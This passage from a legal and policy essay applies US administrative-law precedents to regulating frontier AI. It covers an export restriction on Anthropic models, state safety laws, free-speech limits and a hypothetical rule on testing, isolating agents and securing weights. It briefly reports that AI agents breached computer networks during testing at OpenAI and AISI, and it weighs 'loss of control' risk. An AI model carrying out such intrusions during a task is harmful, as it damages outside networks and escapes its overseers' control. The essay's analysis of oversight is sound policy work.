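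Lawyers doubted that using a model over the internet counts as an export. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* notes that the department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software is not an export. Congress was also considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that the department lacked that power. These arguments would be strong in an ordinary case, but the department's advice is not a limit Congress imposed, and in the Xinjiang case the D.C. Circuit gave no weight to a similar argument from a pending bill.

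A challenger might have had a stronger argument under the law's section on emerging technologies, on which Lutnick partly relied. That section requires the government to identify such technologies through a process that includes notice and comment. It is uncertain whether judges would treat that requirement as a clear limit on a temporary order.

No court decided the question. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its product on Fable, sued in June, arguing that the order exceeded the export-control law. Legion dropped the case after access returned. In Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, one of Legion's lawyers described the issue as whether an agency can shut down commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process".

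Constitutional claims are still possible, and Anthropic might have argued that the government was retaliating against it. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that in February Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over contract terms on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Because the retaliation argument concerns the government's motive, a court could have accepted it without deciding how dangerous Fable was.

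So officials have restricted a frontier model under the federal law that requires the least evidence from them in court. Moloney (2025) describes a similar problem with the department's list of restricted foreign parties, where decisions often lack transparency and judges can do little about it. Anthropic wanted a statutory process based on technical facts, but it did not object to the government having power to block unsafe models. Rozenshtein also thinks Congress has to provide such a process.

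### Why state laws face a lighter test

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require developers of the largest models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents. These duties do not have to pass the test in *Ethyl* because state legislators wrote them into law themselves.

Judges review agencies and legislatures differently because an agency uses power that Congress has delegated on conditions. They ask whether the agency kept to those conditions and reasoned properly. A legislature does not need to compile a record or give reasons. Unless a law affects a fundamental right or uses a suspect classification such as race, judges generally apply rational-basis review, upholding the law if it could rationally serve a legitimate purpose. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the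 Supreme Court said a legislature's choice may be based on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". Wright would not have let the EPA rely on such speculation. When Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked for empirical evidence, he was therefore applying a political standard that no court would have imposed under this test.

State laws are more exposed to pre-emption, in which federal law overrides state law. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws. But Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) notes that none of the main federal attempts to override them has been a statute. The FRONTIER Act as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are central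 to the California and New York laws. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws stand.

### Rules that restrict speech

A rule on AI might also restrict speech, and then the burden of proof can be nearly the reverse of the one in *Ethyl*, where the EPA won with ambiguous studies of lead. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), California cited studies that found a correlation between violent video games and aggression to defend its ban on selling such games to children. The Supreme Court struck down the ban. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that the state "bears the risk of uncertainty" and that ambiguous proof would not be enough.

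How far this applies to AI depends on the rule. Requiring a company to protect a model's files from theft restricts little or no speech. Forbidding a model to discuss certain subjects looks much more like the video-game law. A ban on releasing a model that writes text falls between the two, and companies would call it censorship. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, early in a lawsuit, to hold that a chatbot's output is speech, but her ruling does not bind other judges. Companies might even challenge a duty to publish safety reports as compelled speech, although courts are usually more tolerant of required factual disclosures about a product.

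### Premise 2: the harm meets the threshold

Even if Congress wrote "endanger" into an AI law, sceptics could object that nobody can say whether an AI catastrophe is as remote as the reactor accident in *Carolina Environmental Study Group*. They could also object that the court could have decided the lead case without Wright's remarks on small chances of great harm.

The agency could answer by basing its rule on a less extreme harm. AI agents have already attacked computer networks, and a statute that protects "public safety" could plausibly cover attacks on hospitals or power companies. That danger would be easier to prove, but the agency could then justify only measures that are reasonable against such attacks, not ones that would make sense only if millions of lives were at stake.

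Congress could also define the harm, as SB 53 does. That law covers risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If a federal law included a similar definition, the agency and the judges would have only probability left to argue about.

### Premise 3: a rational basis in the record

The best objection is that the record would be out of date. The EPA took almost 34 months from its first notice on lead to the final rule. An agency regulating AI at that speed would publish a rule based on tests of models that hardly anyone still used.

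The agency can partly avoid the problem by tying the rule to what a model can do, without naming any model. An old model's success is better evidence about its successors than an old model's failure. The agency could therefore still use old results to show that models can break into networks, while companies could not rely for long on a result like that of the novice trial. But this does not help with a danger that no model has yet shown in a test.

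Companies would also say that the agency did not know how many runs had ended without trouble. After *Small Refiner*, the agency should at least ask the companies for those records before it makes an estimate. If they refuse and the agency has no power to compel them, it can fairly point out that the missing data is not its fault.

### Premise 4: reasons and answers

An agency might say that it can't fully explain its rule because describing publicly how a model helps attackers would also help them. This is a better reason for withholding information than the EPA ever had. But it only justifies withholding instructions an attacker could copy. For its tests of models, AISI publishes the number of attempts, the number of successes and which safeguards were off, and that information isn't enough to break into a network. Judges can also read confidential material in private.

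The agency would have to discuss the contrary evidence, especially the novice trial, and explain why results from unmonitored simulated networks are evidence about real companies with security teams. The rule could survive both objections if the agency answered them openly, which the EPA failed to do with the Seven Cities count of adults.

### Premise 5: a remedy that fits the uncertainty

An AI model has no dose to reduce year by year. The closest equivalent is staged access, in which a developer gives a model first to a few organizations, then to more, and stops if something goes wrong. This already happens informally. Mondaq reports that on the day Lutnick relaxed the Mythos restriction, another developer announced that it was releasing its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request. Staging works only while the developer controls the model. Once it publishes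 the model's weights, the numbers needed to run it, anyone with enough computing power can run a copy and the developer can no longer restrict access. So there is a good case for stricter conditions before publishing weights than before a release the developer could reverse.

### An invented rule on testing and security

Now suppose that Congress has told an agency to "control or prohibit" frontier models that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" public safety. The agency goes through informal rulemaking and orders developers to do three things before they release a new model:

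- test whether it can attack computer networks or help people make biological weapons, and send the agency the results;
- isolate and monitor the agents during those tests;
- protect the model's weights from theft.

The record contains AISI's simulated attacks, the reports on the 2026 intrusions, the novice trial, several threat models and the companies' objections. The table applies the approaches of three decisions to that record. The Benzene entry adds the assumption that Congress required substantial evidence and a finding that a significant risk probably exists.

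| Decision | Attacks on networks | Biological weapons | Loss of control over AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Ethyl* | Passes | Probably passes | Uncertain |
| Benzene | Probably passes | Uncertain | Probably fails |
| *Maine Lobstermen's* | Passes | Depends on the agency's assumptions | Fails if the estimate is a worst case |

Under *Ethyl*, the case on network attacks is stronger than the EPA's case on lead in one respect, because investigators have traced a real breach to AI agents. The evidence on biological weapons is mixed, but a pandemic would be so severe that an agency could show a lower probability of harm. An agency would be wise to rest the rule on network attacks and use the biological evidence as support, much as Wright used the dust hypothesis. It would still have to justify the biological tests themselves, and it could hardly require a trial like the one with novices for every model.

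The rule has a weakness the lead rule did not have. The incidents at OpenAI and AISI both happened during testing, so an agency that ordered more tests without better isolation might cause the harm it wanted to prevent. A court following *State Farm* could then strike the rule down for ignoring an important part of the problem. The duty to isolate agents is therefore probably the best supported part of the rule. The duty to protect weights needs its own evidence, such as attempted thefts, because agents carried out the intrusions against outsiders, which doesn't show what thieves could take from developers.

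Under *Benzene*, the agency would need a better idea of how often attacks happen. To use invented numbers, five known breaches would be a rate of one in a thousand if they occurred in 5,000 test runs, but one in a million if they occurred in five million. Stevens thought a one-in-a-thousand chance of death could be significant, but he gave no guidance about breaches, which vary from trivial to deadly. An agency could probably meet this test for network attacks with the companies' records, but might struggle without them.

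The word "probably" causes a different problem for a catastrophe that has never happened. In this invented example, a disaster would kill 10,000 people. Experts disagree about how likely it is, and the agency weights their estimates by how plausible it finds each one.

| Estimated chance per year | Expected deaths per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 30% |
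| 1 in 100 | 100 | 20% |

The weighted average is about 20 expected deaths a year, nearly all of it from the most pessimistic estimate. If 10 expected deaths a year counts as significant, the agency may act under the formula p × H ≥ T. But there is an 80 percent chance that the true figure is below 10. A judge who took Stevens literally could say that a significant risk probably does not exist, while another could say that the average is the risk and that it is significant. Stevens did not have to choose between these readings. He did let OSHA use cautious assumptions with reputable scientific support, which would help the agency if the pessimists were respected researchers with data. They have little data on loss of control, so the agency would probably lose.

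***Maine Lobstermen's*.** Under this decision, with the same figures, the agency could not justify publishing 100 expected deaths as its estimate by saying that the public deserves the benefit of the doubt. It could publish all three estimates, explain the weights, and then act on the average, since the invented statute covers danger that "may reasonably be anticipated" and does not require harm to be likely. An agency could easily break this rule without noticing. If it assumed that every attacker was an expert, every safeguard was off and no defender was watching, its estimate would combine three worst cases. AISI tests models in roughly those conditions to find out what they can do, which is reasonable for a test but not for a forecast.

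If Congress had written "likely to endanger", the evidence about networks could still be enough to uphold the rule. The biological part would probably fail, and any part based on loss of control almost certainly would.

### The same record and a ban on release

Suppose the agency has the same evidence of danger but instead forbids the release of any model more capable than those already on sale until its developer proves that it cannot cause a catastrophe. The statute allows this in principle, since its text includes the word "prohibit".

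Under *Ethyl*, the ban would probably fail on this record because of the agency's choice of remedy, not its finding of danger. The July breach happened while OpenAI was testing its agents, so a ban on release would not have prevented it. The breach is the best evidence for the testing rule, but it is much weaker evidence for the ban. The agency would also have to explain why staged access and better safeguards were not enough. The D.C. Circuit noted that the EPA had discussed the alternatives to its lead rule and why it rejected them, and an agency that had not tried anything milder would find it hard to do the same.

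The agency would also have to consider what people would use instead, even without a clause on substitutes like the one in section 211. Some would turn to models they can download, perhaps with weaker safeguards. Companies that use AI to find their own security flaws would lose the newest tools, while criminals might not. The answer could change if tests showed that new models were far more dangerous than anything people could download, and that developers could not control them during a limited release.

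Under *Benzene* the ban would fail more clearly, because it presumes danger unless industry proves otherwise, as OSHA's policy on carcinogens did. It also requires developers to prove that something can never happen, which none could do. The agency would have a further problem under *Maine Lobstermen's*, because the ban rests on no estimate of probability and resolves every doubt in favour of safety. Ginsburg would allow that only if Congress had said so.

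Congress can place the burden of proof on companies by statute, as it did when it required drug companies to prove that their products are safe and effective before selling them. Londoño dislikes that system and does not want it for AI, but concedes that the Food and Drug Administration has to decide on technical grounds under a law with defined limits. A similar statute for AI would remove most of the objections based on the Benzene decision, though the ban might still face a free-speech challenge.

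A narrower order would do better under all three decisions. The agency might hold back one model for up to 60 days because it failed a published test, give written reasons, and offer the developer a prompt chance to respond. The failed test would give the agency evidence about that model, and if the agency was wrong, the developer would lose weeks of sales rather than a whole generation of products. The Commerce Department's restriction on Fable lasted 18 days, so officials could have imposed almost the same restriction within this limit, but they would have had to give written reasons.
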